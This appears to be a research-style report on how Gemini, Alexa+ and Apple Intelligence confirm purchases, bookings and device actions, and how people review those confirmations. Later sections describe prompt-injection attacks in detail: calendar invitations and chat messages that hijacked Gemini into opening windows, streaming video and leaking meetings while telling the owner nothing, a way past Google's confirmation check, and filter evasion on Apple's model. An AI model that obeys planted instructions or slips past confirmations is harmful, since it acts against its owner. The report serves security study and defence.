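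Siddiqui found that phones running Android 17 download a list of permitted apps from Google's servers, and that apps missing from the list can't take part. Zomato is on the list, but its competitor Swiggy isn't. Phones still on Android 16 don't receive the list. Each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so a fake copy of a listed app wouldn't qualify. On 12 November the list had 114 apps, eight more than two days before, and phones on an experimental version of Android had another 20.

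A fixed list helps contain Gemini because Gemini can't add apps to it, whatever it has read. Google can change the list without releasing a new version of Android, and could presumably remove an app quickly after an attack.

But the list of apps has expanded to include Outlook, Slack and Microsoft Teams, which adds risk because much of what they display comes from other people. A stranger can email someone more easily than plant text in a supermarket's catalogue. Siddiqui found that Gemini can't yet automate Outlook or Word directly, although both are listed, so Google still has time to decide how strictly to require confirmation before Gemini sends an email.

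### Whether an app can opt out

A developer who doesn't want Gemini to use AppFunctions can leave them out of the app. Screen automation seems to offer no equivalent. Google tells developers that an app can be automated without changes, that the device owner's permission is enough, and that the assistant may limit which apps it automates. Its guide to Computer Control describes no setting that lets developers opt out.

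An app could indirectly avoid screen automation by becoming a Connected App, since Google writes that screen automation won't work on apps that are available as Connected Apps. Through such a connection, a shop could give Gemini a function that fills the basket but none that pays, which would be a much firmer limit than a pause that Gemini "may" make. The shop would have to build the connection, and Google would have to accept it.

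Developers arguably should have no veto over assistants using their apps. The app is on the owner's phone, the owner is allowed to tap its buttons, and a shop that wants people to see its advertisements has an obvious motive to keep assistants out. A bank has a better reason to object, because it may have to deal with a mistaken payment. Google's list could treat the two differently, but Google would then be deciding which developers' objections count.

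Owners can refuse screen automation more easily, through a page in Gemini's settings with the options "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". This permission covers Google's assistant as a whole, so it is much less precise than the AppFunctions permission, which Android tracks separately for each pair of assistant and app.

### Rival assistants

Google's documentation reserves Computer Control for assistants that come with the phone, which in principle includes one made by the manufacturer. But according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, it is "currently reserved for Google’s services". 9to5Google found that the Google app was the only one listed for the permission in the test version of Android 16. Users can install another assistant but can't grant it the permission.

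On 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to open both routes to competitors under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large technology platforms. Google must do so in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Access must be free, and owners must consent to it for each assistant they choose.

An assistant with these permissions can read and operate a person's apps, which creates a security risk. The Commission therefore lets Google restrict both features to assistants that meet published standards for privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent third parties will certify the assistants, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because it returns to Google some of the discretion that the Commission's April draft had removed.

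The standards will matter because so many of the checks are in Gemini rather than Android. A rival assistant would presumably inherit Android's permission dialog, the ban on starting from a locked phone and the block on permission screens, but it wouldn't inherit Gemini's pause at the checkout. Google could make that pause a condition of certification, or build a payment check into Android for every assistant, including its own. It has to publish draft terms by 1 February 2027.

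## Alexa+: confirming bookings, purchases and messages by voice

A small Echo speaker has no screen, so Alexa+, the assistant Amazon rebuilt around generative AI in 2025, has to read an order aloud and judge from the reply whether the customer agreed. By contrast, a phone owner can check the grocery basket Gemini has filled before paying. Amazon requires explicit confirmation before a payment. Its descriptions of restaurant bookings are looser, and its documentation for contacting a tradesperson lists no final confirmation question.

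Alexa+ handles most of these tasks by connecting to other companies' services over the internet. *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (Yoshitake, 2025) announced three developer kits for this and named OpenTable and Grubhub among the early partners. In 2026, Amazon's documentation focuses on two ways to connect. With the Category SDK, a business fits its service to Amazon's template for a common task, such as ordering food, and Amazon supplies the conversation. With the MCP Toolkit, a business connects its own server through the Model Context Protocol, the standard Windows also uses for its connectors, and can design its own screens. Amazon calls the result of either method an add-on.

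### What Alexa+ asks before each kind of booking

Amazon describes Alexa+'s confirmation questions in its developer documentation and in customer help pages, including *How to Book Rides with Alexa+*, *About Ticketing with Alexa+* and *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+*.

| Request | What Alexa+ asks before acting | What the partner service does |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant table | Details such as time and party size, and permission to share contact details | Finds free tables, takes the booking and emails the customer |
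| Ride | Which kind of ride, then confirmation of the request | Charges the default card on the customer's ride account |
| Event tickets | Date, venue and seats, then confirmation of the details | Emails the tickets |
| Haircut or massage | Confirmation of the appointment details | Takes the booking and emails the customer |
| Food delivery | Confirmation after a preview of the full cost | Calculates the cost, charges the customer and creates the order |
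| Home repair, matched automatically | Confirmation after an estimate, fees and the cancellation policy | Prices the job and assigns a professional |
| Home repair, chosen by the customer | Questions about the job, then which professional to contact | Passes the request to the professional |

For restaurant bookings, Alexa+ asks permission only to share the customer's data. According to Amazon's *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+*, Alexa asks whether it may share profile details with the reservation service. The page doesn't mention Alexa reading back the date, time and party size before booking. Similarly, Amazon's developer documentation specifies a single call that creates the reservation once Alexa+ has access to the customer's name, email address and phone number. Amazon's test notes for developers say the customer grants this access in the Alexa app before the first booking, so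 Alexa may not ask permission for later bookings at all.

A demonstration in the video *Data Driven* (2025) follows this pattern. A customer asks for a table for four in Queen Anne, a Seattle neighbourhood, and Alexa offers times at a restaurant called Grappa. The customer answers "How about 5:30?" and Alexa books the table and adds it to the calendar. The customer might only have been considering 5:30, but a mistaken booking is usually easy to cancel. Some restaurants charge cancellation fees, though, so failing to read the details back before booking could cost the customer money.

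Amazon's newer *Functional Requirements*, last updated in July 2026, are stricter. To pass certification, an add-on used on a device without a screen must read back all key details and get an explicit "yes" before any commitment. A restaurant booking seems to count as a commitment, so a booking like the one in the video would probably break the rule on a screenless Echo.

The certification rules require explicit confirmation before any cancellation, but the help pages for rides and local services describe it only when there is a fee. Alexa then mentions the fee and cancels only if the customer agrees. A customer can still lose something when there is no fee, such as the last available appointment before a wedding.

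The clearest gap in confirmation occurs when a customer contacts a tradesperson. According to Amazon's documentation, when a customer chooses a plumber from a list, Alexa+ sends the plumber a description of the job and the customer's contact details. The documentation lists no step in which the customer hears the message first. The risk is modest, since the customer asked to reach a plumber and no money changes hands. But Alexa+ writes the description from a conversation it may have misheard, and nobody can withdraw the message once the plumber has read it. Amazon's certification rules list payment, cancellation and deletion as high-consequence actions, but not sending a message.

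### Which checks come from Amazon and which from the partner

A purchase through an add-on passes back and forth between Amazon's servers and the partner's. Suppose a customer asks an Echo to buy flowers for a friend:

1. Alexa+ opens a checkout session on the florist's server and sends the items the customer chose.
2. The florist's server returns the price, the tax and the types of payment it accepts, and flags anything missing, such as the delivery address.
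3. Alexa+ collects the address and the server recalculates the total.
4. Alexa+ asks for a voice PIN, lets the customer choose a card and gets confirmation of the purchase.
5. Alexa+ sends the payment details, and the florist charges the card and creates the order.

Amazon handles the fourth step itself, and its checkout guide forbids partners from building their own card forms or PIN prompts. Customers therefore don't have to learn a different payment routine for each shop, and a dishonest add-on can't claim that asking for a PIN is normal.

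The florist, in turn, has to trust Amazon that the customer consented. According to Amazon's checkout reference, the body of the final request contains only the payment method, not the items, the total, or any record of what the customer heard or answered. If Alexa+ mistook a cough for a "yes", the florist's server would receive the same request as if the customer had agreed.

The partner can still check the payment. The certification rules require it to reject a charge that differs from the quoted amount, to give the full price with taxes and fees before the customer confirms, and to detect duplicate bookings. Alexa+ also attaches a unique key to each payment request. If a network fault makes Alexa+ resend the request, the florist's server recognizes the key and returns the earlier result without charging the customer again. Ordinary code can carry out these deterministic checks, which protect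 customers from paying the wrong price but not from buying flowers they didn't want.

For food orders, Alexa+ first requests a preview, which calculates the total without charging anyone, and then submits the order. Amazon's documentation for the submission step includes the warning "Never call without user confirmation". The submission request needs only the order's identification number, so a restaurant service couldn't tell if Alexa+ had skipped the confirmation. Amazon doesn't specify in the documentation whether ordinary code blocks unconfirmed orders or whether it relies on the model to follow the warning.

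Customers have fewer options once they have placed an order. The operation that cancels a food order works only before the order is submitted, and cancelling a checkout session doesn't cancel the purchase. Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+* directs customers with problems to the company that sold them the service. Some partners add their own step. Ticketmaster, for example, requires people who buy through Alexa to claim their tickets from an email. This keeps a stranger from getting the tickets, but it happens after payment.

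### Confirmation in older Alexa skills

Before Alexa+, developers extended Alexa with skills, voice apps that people start by name. A skill's developer is responsible for much more of the confirmation than with Alexa+.

In the Alexa Skills Kit, a request such as "order two large pizzas" becomes an intent with slots for details such as the number and size. A developer can require the customer to confirm one slot, the whole intent, or neither. Alexa then asks for any required confirmation and marks the request as confirmed or denied. The skill's code has to respect that mark, and a careless developer could write code that places the order even when the request is marked as denied.

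A newer tool in the kit works from sample dialogues. In Amazon's *Tutorial*, the developer of a weather skill adds a line in which Alexa asks "You want the weather for {city}, right?" and then adds the reply that counts as a yes. A developer would add a confirmation to a riskier request, such as a money transfer, in the same way.

Amazon's *Requirements for Skills that Allow Purchases* makes skills that sell physical goods or services confirm the seller, products, delivery details and total by voice. The skill itself must ask for confirmation, and Amazon can check only during certification whether it does. In Alexa+ checkout, Amazon's own software asks for confirmation instead.

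### How a spoken confirmation works

An error in any of several steps of interpretation can spoil a spoken confirmation. An Echo listens for its wake word, usually "Alexa", and then sends what it hears to Amazon's servers, where software turns the sound into text. A model then works out what the customer wants and fills in the details. Alexa reads the details back and reopens the microphone for the answer, so the customer doesn't have to repeat the wake word. The system must then decide whether the answer was a yes, a no, a correction or a remark to someone else.

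The read-back gives the customer a chance to catch an earlier mistake, such as Alexa hearing "fifteen" as "fifty". But Alexa+ composes the wording itself, and Amazon's *Design Guide* tells partners that they can influence it only through the data they send back.

Amazon also warns partners about options that their servers accept but ignore. For example, a hotel might tell Alexa+ that it accepts requests for a ground-floor room, but its server books whatever is free. If a customer who uses a wheelchair asks for a ground-floor room, Alexa+ may read one back, and the customer may confirm a booking that doesn't exist. Amazon calls the result "confidently wrong answers" and tells partners to remove any option they don't support.

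Customers may also change the subject during a booking. In an example from Amazon's *Design Guide*, a customer returns to a half-finished hotel booking in Las Vegas, and Alexa describes a king suite at $479 a night. The customer asks about the weather there, then tells Alexa to book "that room". Alexa has to identify which room the customer meant, and it replies with the booking details and the total including taxes and fees. The customer asked for the room knowing only the nightly rate, so Alexa should get the customer's agreement after giving the total.

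Long orders are hard to check by ear. Amazon asks add-ons to offer at most five options at a time and recommends keeping spoken replies under 30 seconds. That is enough time to confirm a restaurant booking but not a family's weekly groceries. People can also approve a written prompt without reading it, but the text stays on the screen while they decide. A listener who misses the delivery address has to ask for it again, and many will be too impatient to do so.

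Alexa can also reveal things to other people that the customer wants to keep private. Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday* describes how Alexa+ spoiled a surprise in a shared household. The reporter concluded that the assistant was working as intended and recommended turning off announcements of product titles, which gives customers more privacy but less information about what the account has ordered. This is one family's experience, and Amazon's documentation gives no figures for how often Alexa+ misinterprets a confirmation.

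### The Portland message of 2018

In May 2018, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported that an Echo in Portland, Oregon, had recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The employee phoned the couple and told them to unplug their Alexa devices. They believed him when he mentioned that they had been talking about hardwood floors.

Amazon explained the event as a chain of mishearings:

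1. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke up.
2. Alexa interpreted the next part of the conversation as a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked aloud who the message was for, and interpreted more of the conversation as a name in the couple's contact list.
4. Alexa asked aloud whether that contact was right, and heard the background talk as "right".

Amazon called this sequence of events unlikely and said it was looking for ways to make it even less likely. The woman said she had heard no warning that the Echo was about to send anything. Both accounts can be true if Alexa spoke quietly or the couple were talking over it, but then the questions served no purpose, because the couple didn't hear them.

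The chain is less improbable than it appears. If the four mishearings were independent and each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, all four would occur together once in 100 million cases. But the couple kept talking, so the Echo had speech to misinterpret each time it listened for an answer. In a silent room, the exchange would have ended at the first question. With millions of Echoes in homes, even a rare sequence will happen to somebody.

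The confirmation word also mattered, because "right" is common in conversation. So is "yes", which Amazon now requires on devices without a screen. A customer's own four-digit code would almost never come up by chance in a conversation about floors. Asking the customer to repeat the recipient's name would also have been safer. Alexa could also have treated an unclear answer as a refusal, which would have delayed a willing customer by only a few seconds.

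### The doll's houses of 2017

In an earlier case, Alexa heard the request correctly. In January 2017, American news outlets reported that a six-year-old girl in Dallas had asked her family's Echo for a doll's house. Alexa ordered one, along with four pounds of cookies. Asking for confirmation doesn't help much when the child who made the request is also the one who answers.

A presenter on the San Diego station CW6 repeated the girl's request on air while covering the story, and some viewers told the station that their own Echoes had tried to order doll's houses. None of those orders seems to have gone through. Amazon told customers that they could say no when Alexa asked them to confirm, turn off voice purchasing, or set a code.

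The confirmation worked well against the broadcast because the presenter didn't answer Alexa's question. An advertiser or prankster could answer it by leaving a pause and then saying "yes", though the timing would be hard to get right.

Children still buy things by voice. Tom's Guide published a parent's account of children who bought "Extreme Fart Extension" through Alexa, along with advice on turning off voice purchasing.

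### Purchase settings, codes and recognized voices

An Echo has no lock screen, so a visitor, a child or a television can start a request as easily as the account holder. Customers can restrict purchases in three ways in the Alexa app.

The bluntest of the three safeguards is to turn voice purchasing off, which Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* describes as choosing "No one" in the purchase controls. It is also the most reliable, because it doesn't depend on judging who is speaking or what they meant.

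A customer can also set a four-digit voice code. Alexa asks for it only if the customer has turned it on, according to Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* and Android Police. The code works well against purchases triggered by mishearing or broadcasts. It works less well within a family, because the customer says it aloud and even a young child can overhear and remember it.

The third option limits purchases to voices that Alexa recognizes. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* says that this "ensures that only recognized household members place orders". That is too strong, because speaker recognition judges how similar a voice is to stored samples, so a good recording or a sibling with a similar voice might pass. Combining recognition with a code would give better protection than either alone.

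The voice restriction also has exceptions, including Kindle books, Audible, Prime Video, Alexa skills and Amazon Pay transactions. If the children's purchase counted as a skill, voice recognition would not have stopped it. It is unclear how the Amazon Pay exception applies to Alexa+ add-ons. Partners must register with Amazon Pay before they can accept cards from a customer's Amazon wallet, so some purchases from outside companies might also be exempt.

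Some purchases involve no confirmation at the time. heise online's *Alexa+: New Features Aim to Encourage Shopping* reports that Amazon has been rolling out a function that buys products automatically. The customer presumably sets the conditions in advance. This may suit someone waiting for a discount on a coffee machine, but they would discover a mistake in their instructions only after the purchase.

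### Confirming on a screen or a phone

A screen makes long orders easier to review. Amazon promises customers ordering food that they will see every item, its quantity and price, and the total before they buy. Thurrott's *Alexa+ Introduces Conversational Food Ordering Experience on Uber Eats and Grubhub* reported that conversational ordering worked only on the Echo Show 8 and larger displays. For rides, Amazon's *Ride Booking Category Add-ons* describes a card showing a map, the pickup point and payment information for the customer to review before confirming.

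Amazon's certification rules require the spoken and displayed details to match. On-screen text must be legible at arm's length, and Amazon recommends, but doesn't require, that the price be visible without scrolling. Customers can also tap instead of speaking, which removes the risk that Alexa mishears the answer. But anyone in the household, including a child, can tap a kitchen display as easily as they can talk to a speaker.

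A phone is better for confirming who is agreeing, because it is usually locked. Alexa+ already uses the phone for some steps, such as linking an account with another company's service. The customer does this once per service, by scanning a QR code on the Echo's screen or following a notification in the Alexa app and then signing in. Sending a notification to the account holder's phone before every large purchase would have caught both the misheard message in Portland and the order in Dallas, provided the parent's phone was locked. Customers who bought a voice assistant to avoid reaching for their phones might find these notifications irritating, so they would be best kept for expensive or irreversible actions.

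### Locks, garages and lights

Alexa carries out most smart-home commands as soon as it hears them. Turning on a lamp needs no confirmation because a mistake is easy to reverse. A mistake with a door is harder to reverse, and Amazon was slow to let Alexa open doors.

Fortune (2016) reported that owners of August smart locks couldn't unlock their doors through Alexa because of security constraints. Jason Johnson, August's chief executive, explained that Apple's Siri was tied to an individual and Alexa wasn't yet. An iPhone belongs to one person, but an Echo responds to anyone in the room, and perhaps to someone shouting through an open window.

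When Amazon later allowed unlocking, it added several safeguards, according to Consumer Reports at the time. The feature is off until the owner re-enters their Amazon password and sets a PIN. The owner must then speak the PIN every time they unlock the door, and Alexa disables the feature after three wrong attempts. A burglar guessing a random four-digit PIN would have about 3 chances in 10,000, but would be much more likely to learn it by listening near the door when somebody comes home. Schlage (2023), a lock maker, advises owners to change the PIN regularly.

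Schlage also notes that owners can include unlocking in an Alexa routine, a series of actions that one phrase or event sets off. A routine that unlocked the door without asking for the PIN would undo the protection, so an owner should test the routine before relying on it. For garage doors and alarm panels, the company that connects the device to Alexa may also require a PIN.

### Why containing the speaker does little

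Windows can keep an agent out of a folder because the folder is on the PC and Windows controls access to it. An Echo holds little that an agent could damage. It mainly captures speech and plays replies, while purchases take place between Amazon's servers and the partner's. Even a perfect sandbox on the speaker would not have stopped the doll's house order, because the request was an ordinary use of the microphone. Unplugging the Echo prevents new requests but does not cancel an order already placed with a partner, such as a florist.

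Account limits therefore matter most, because they hold even if Alexa misunderstands a request. A customer can turn off voice purchasing, unlink a service they no longer use, or put a card with a low spending limit on the ride account that Alexa charges.

Confirmations also help against hidden instructions. Amazon tells partners that the data their servers return reaches the model, so a hotel listing or customer review could contain text that tries to steer it. Researchers have shown this with Gemini in the home. If such text led Alexa+ to start an unwanted booking, the customer would have to notice it when Alexa+ read the details back. A voice code would protect better, as long as Amazon's ordinary software checks the digits and the model can't skip asking for them.

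## What attacks on Gemini and Apple Intelligence showed

Researchers have hijacked Google's Gemini and the language model inside Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Both companies changed their software afterwards. The attacks on Gemini made it operate household devices and open apps. The attack on Apple's model did not involve Siri AI, which Apple released later with its own checks on actions.

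### Calendar invitations that redirected Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and the Gemini-based version of Google Assistant. They assumed an attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document, but has no access to the victim's devices and no expertise in machine learning. The researchers ran every experiment on their own accounts.

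In most of the tests, the researchers put the malicious text in the title of an invitation. Nothing happened when the invitation arrived. When the owner later asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, the title entered the conversation along with the genuine appointments. Gemini took the unwanted action in the same conversation, after the owner sent an ordinary reply.

Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the owner has responded. The stricter settings would block invitations from many strangers, but the researchers expect most people to keep the default. They also point out that the attacker might be a boss, a spouse or a former friend, whose invitations would still get through.

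The study covers 14 scenarios, three of which had physical effects: Gemini opened the windows in an apartment, turned on the boiler and turned on the lights. In others, Gemini deleted a calendar event, read abuse aloud or recommended an investment the attacker had chosen.

On Android, Gemini also opened other apps. It started Zoom and streamed the owner's video to the attacker's meeting. It opened a web page that revealed the owner's approximate location and started a download. It sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server and, in another test, the subject of an email. These attacks worked only on Android because they relied on Gemini's permission to launch apps, which then used their own permissions. Gemini was a confused deputy because it let the sender of an invitation start the owner's camera, which the sender had no right to do.

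Nassi and colleagues ran 11 of the 14 scenarios. They did not test phishing or a self-spreading worm, but argued that both would work because related attacks had. They also did not demonstrate planting disinformation in Gemini's long-term memory, because Rehberger had already published a demonstration.

Google had already partly separated the assistant into agents. A central model, the orchestrator, gives tasks to smaller agents for the calendar, the home and so on. Each agent keeps its working context private, and only the orchestrator can start another agent. But the calendar agent has to send back its results so that the owner can get an answer, and the malicious event title went back with them. The orchestrator then used the home agent as the title instructed. Separating the agents gave little protection because the orchestrator read all their results and could use all their tools.

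### How the authors scored the risk

The scoring method adapts ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars, and combines impact with likelihood. The researchers rated the impact of each scenario from negligible to critical on money, disruption to daily life, safety and privacy, and kept the worst of the four ratings. They rated opening the windows critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the owner at home, and severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in. They rated turning on the boiler or the lights moderate.

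Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. For most scenarios, the authors' descriptions give these scores:

- 3 for equipment, since a laptop is enough
- 2 for expertise, about that of a computer science graduate
- 3 for opportunity, since the attack can happen at any time
- 2 for knowledge, since the attacker needs the victim's email address
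- 3 for preparation, which takes less than a day
- 2 for the victim's part, which is a routine request

The average is 15/6, or 2.5, and the authors call anything from 2.4 upwards "very likely". That label is misleading outside the study because it describes how easy the attack would be for someone who wanted to try it, and doesn't account for how many people are trying.

| Scenarios | Risk rating | Estimated rating with the authors' proposed defences |
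|---|---|---|
| Streaming the owner's video, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, turning on the boiler, turning on the lights, locating the owner | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

According to the abstract, 73% of the threats were rated high to critical, but in the study's own list the figure is 10 of 14, or 71%.

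The last column is an estimate, because the authors didn't build the defences and repeat the attacks. They propose isolating the agents' contexts more strictly, limiting chains of actions, and asking the owner to confirm anything that draws on outside data. They also suggest processing a request twice, with and without the outside content, and checking with the owner when the resulting actions differ. If a question about next week's meetings opened a window only when the outside content was included, the difference would expose the attack. But the check would also interrupt many legitimate requests. If an owner asks Gemini to add the ingredients in Lisa's email to a shopping list, the result is supposed to depend on the email.

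The authors assume that, with these defences in place, an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, expertise in AI, inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. This lowers the likelihood score to 7/6, or 1.17, just under the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely". If an attacker needed only a single server, the score would rise to 1.33, and all six scenarios in the top two rows would be high risk instead of medium. The claim that defences would reduce the worst attacks to medium risk therefore depends on small judgements about an attacker nobody has observed.

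### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. Google's statement, reproduced in the study, describes stronger user confirmations, better handling of suspicious links, and classifiers that look for malicious instructions in what Gemini reads.

Of Google's changes, the confirmations are the most relevant to the attacks on the windows and the boiler. Google says Gemini now needs explicit approval for potentially risky operations that involve Workspace data (such as email and calendars), actions across apps, or control of devices. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events. Gemini finds three, shows their details and asks the user to confirm.

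According to the same post, Google also adds instructions around the content to remind the model of the owner's task, and notifies the owner when a defence blocks something. Nassi and colleagues write that these defences were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests.

Google reran the original attacks along with many variations and reported that the new defences were robust, but it gave no success rates. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* reports that Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, said Google fixed the problem before anyone could exploit it. Google is best placed to know this, but outsiders can't check it.

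In April 2026, Google was more cautious about the problem as a whole. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem isn't something "you 'solve' and move on". The post classes user confirmations as deterministic defences, along with link checks and rules about which tools may follow one another. A central policy engine controls all three, so Google can respond to a new attack by changing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. Google also measures each defence by simulating attacks with and without it, but it hasn't published the results, which would be the best available evidence on whether the confirmations work.

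### How researchers got past the new confirmation

Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) describes how Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, one of the three authors, went on to test the repaired assistant. Before Gemini took a powerful action, Google's new check tested whether the owner's reply, such as "yes", followed logically from what Gemini had just asked. Yair found ways to make the owner hear one question while the check evaluated the reply against another, so the owner agreed to something harmless and Gemini treated the answer as permission for something else.

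SafeBreach used this to control smart-home devices again. It also planted false information in Gemini's memory, which affected every device linked to the owner's Google account. The attack no longer needed a calendar invitation. Gemini on Android can read out notifications, so a message from an ordinary chat app could carry the hidden text. According to Paganini (2026), in *Fake Context Alignment*, Yair spent months on the work. The original study had predicted that preparation time for an attack on a well-defended assistant, although Google's defences differed from the set the study proposed.

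SafeBreach reported the new attack in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that updated classifiers had mitigated it. Classifiers are probabilistic, so a sufficiently different text might still get through. The flaw was that a spoken "yes" doesn't identify what the person agreed to. The Echo in Portland similarly took "right" from an unrelated conversation as confirmation. For an action such as opening a window, it would be more reliable to have ordinary code display the exact action in fixed wording and accept only a tap beside it.

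Another attack, published in January 2026, relied on creating a calendar event, an action that looks too minor to need confirmation. The security company Miggo sent a calendar invitation that led Gemini to summarise the owner's private meetings and write the summary into a new event. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) reports that in many company calendars the attacker could read the summary. Gemini told the owner only that the time slot was free. Google confirmed and mitigated the flaw.

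Adding an event is easy to undo, but if other people can see the event, adding it is also a way to send them information. As with Apple's timer label, the risk can't be judged from the type of action. Here it depends on who can see the event.

### The test of Apple's on-device model

RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA cybersecurity conference, tested a different part of the system, the small language model that Apple Intelligence runs on the device. Apps can use the model through the Foundation Models framework but can't access its internals. Apple doesn't explain in much detail how it prevents misuse, but the researchers concluded that filters examine all of the model's input and output.

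RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes an attack that combined two techniques, one to make the model do what the attacker wanted and one to get past the filters. For each trial, the researchers randomly drew parts of a prompt from prepared collections, which included Wikipedia paragraphs as innocent content. They added the attack and sent the result to the model through the operating system, according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac.

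The attack succeeded on 76 of 100 random prompts. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 67% to 83%. A more precise figure would matter little, because an attacker who fails can usually send another message.

An attack succeeded if the model produced the result the attacker chose. In the published example, it insulted the user. RSAC warns that an attacker could also manipulate whatever data and functions an app gives the model, such as health records in a fitness app or family videos in an editing app. RSAC doesn't report doing this to a real app. The harm would depend on how the developer built the app. If the app only asks the model to shorten a paragraph, a hijacked model can return a bad paragraph, but if the app lets the model delete videos, the user could lose them.

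RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were already using apps exposed to the attack. The researchers counted App Store reviews of apps that Apple had highlighted and assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one, which accounts for the tenfold range. The estimate is rough and does not count victims.

On 15 October 2025, RSAC told Apple about the attack. Apple hardened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, and RSAC advises people with older versions to update. Apple hasn't publicly explained what it changed, according to AppleInsider, and RSAC's report doesn't give the attack's success rate against the updated systems. RSAC had seen no sign that criminals were using the attack.

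### Why the result doesn't apply directly to Siri AI

RSAC tested the model, not Siri AI. Siri AI uses different models, which Apple built in collaboration with Google's Gemini, according to SlashGear. The test also didn't include the risk evaluation that Siri AI runs before an app's action. The 76% therefore doesn't estimate how often an attack on Siri AI would succeed.

The test is more relevant to agents that developers build into their own apps with the Foundation Models framework, since RSAC also reached the model through that framework. Before the update, developers who relied on the model to ignore hostile text and didn't check each tool call in code would have had little protection.

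A useful test of Siri AI would hide instructions in emails and messages, let the assistant read them, and count how often it took a harmful action without a confirmation prompt. It would also count how often people accepted the prompts that did appear. No such test seems to have been published by late November 2026. The early published trials tested usefulness. In one, reported by Christoffel (2026) in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, the journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests.

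The research on Gemini has a similar gap. SafeBreach and Miggo tested the assistant before Google announced screen automation in February 2026, so their results don't cover the permission dialog, the limit on apps or the pause at checkout. The findings also don't show how Alexa+ or Copilot Actions would fare, because those products have different confirmations and different limits on what a hijacked model can reach.

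### What an attack test can measure

A successful attack proves that one version of a product was vulnerable under the conditions of the test, which is enough to refute a claim that the product is safe. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of safety, since someone else might succeed with different text. So Google's statement that its repaired assistant withstood the original attacks and variations of them could be true even though Yair soon found a new way to attack it.

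An owner's risk of harm depends on more than an attack's success rate. Someone has to send the hostile text, the owner has to let the assistant read it, and the resulting action has to get past any further checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that one owner in 10,000 receives such a text in a year, half of those owners have the assistant read it, and the model follows the text's instructions 76% of the time. The model would then follow an attacker's instructions for about 38 owners in a million. If one owner in ten received the text, the number would be 38,000 in a million at the same 76% success rate.

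Researchers also look for an attack that works and publish that one, which makes a product appear weaker than it would be against a careless attacker. But a fixed set of 100 prompts doesn't measure what a determined attacker could do by adjusting a text for months.

The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because the owner of a device hit by Miggo's attack would have had little reason to report it. Gemini gave the owner a normal answer while it copied the private meetings. Attackers have also begun to put instructions for AI assistants into real phishing emails. The security company Barracuda analysed one such campaign in October 2026 but did not say how widespread it was, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

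In that campaign, the hidden text could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, so that the owner would open it and click the link. Because the assistant would only write a misleading summary, and wouldn't send, delete or open anything, no confirmation prompt would appear and a sandbox would have nothing to block.

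## Do people check what they approve?

A confirmation protects people only if they read it and can tell from it when something is wrong. All the designs described so far rely on this at some point, from the folder prompt in Windows to the spoken "yes" that Amazon requires on an Echo. Vendors have published very little about how people answer these prompts, so the evidence comes from older permission screens, coding agents, and experiments in which people supervise a simulated assistant.

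### Permission screens on early Android phones

In 2012, Android showed an app's full list of permissions once, before installation, and the owner had to accept all of them or not install the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, about 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Egelman (2012), a co-author, reported in a talk that 42% of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed.

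The laboratory group was small, so 17% is only about four people, and the survey figure is self-reported. But people tend to overstate their caution, so the true share was probably no higher.

The screen also came at a bad moment, when the owner had already decided they wanted the app. Since Android 6, released in 2015, apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions while running, and the owner can refuse one and allow the rest. A request for the microphone is much easier to judge when it appears just after the owner taps a record button. Android 10 let owners limit location access to the time they are using the app, and Android 11 added "Only this time" for location, the camera and the microphone.

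### User Account Control in Windows Vista and Windows 7

Windows Vista introduced User Account Control, the prompt for changes that need administrator rights, and many people hated it. Microsoft's *User Account Control* reports, from the company's own usage data, that in Vista's first several months a prompt appeared in half of all sessions (a session ran from logon to logoff, or for 24 hours) and 775,312 different programs triggered prompts. Many of those programs didn't need administrator rights. By August 2008, developers had changed enough software to cut the number of programs triggering prompts by 78%, to 168,149.

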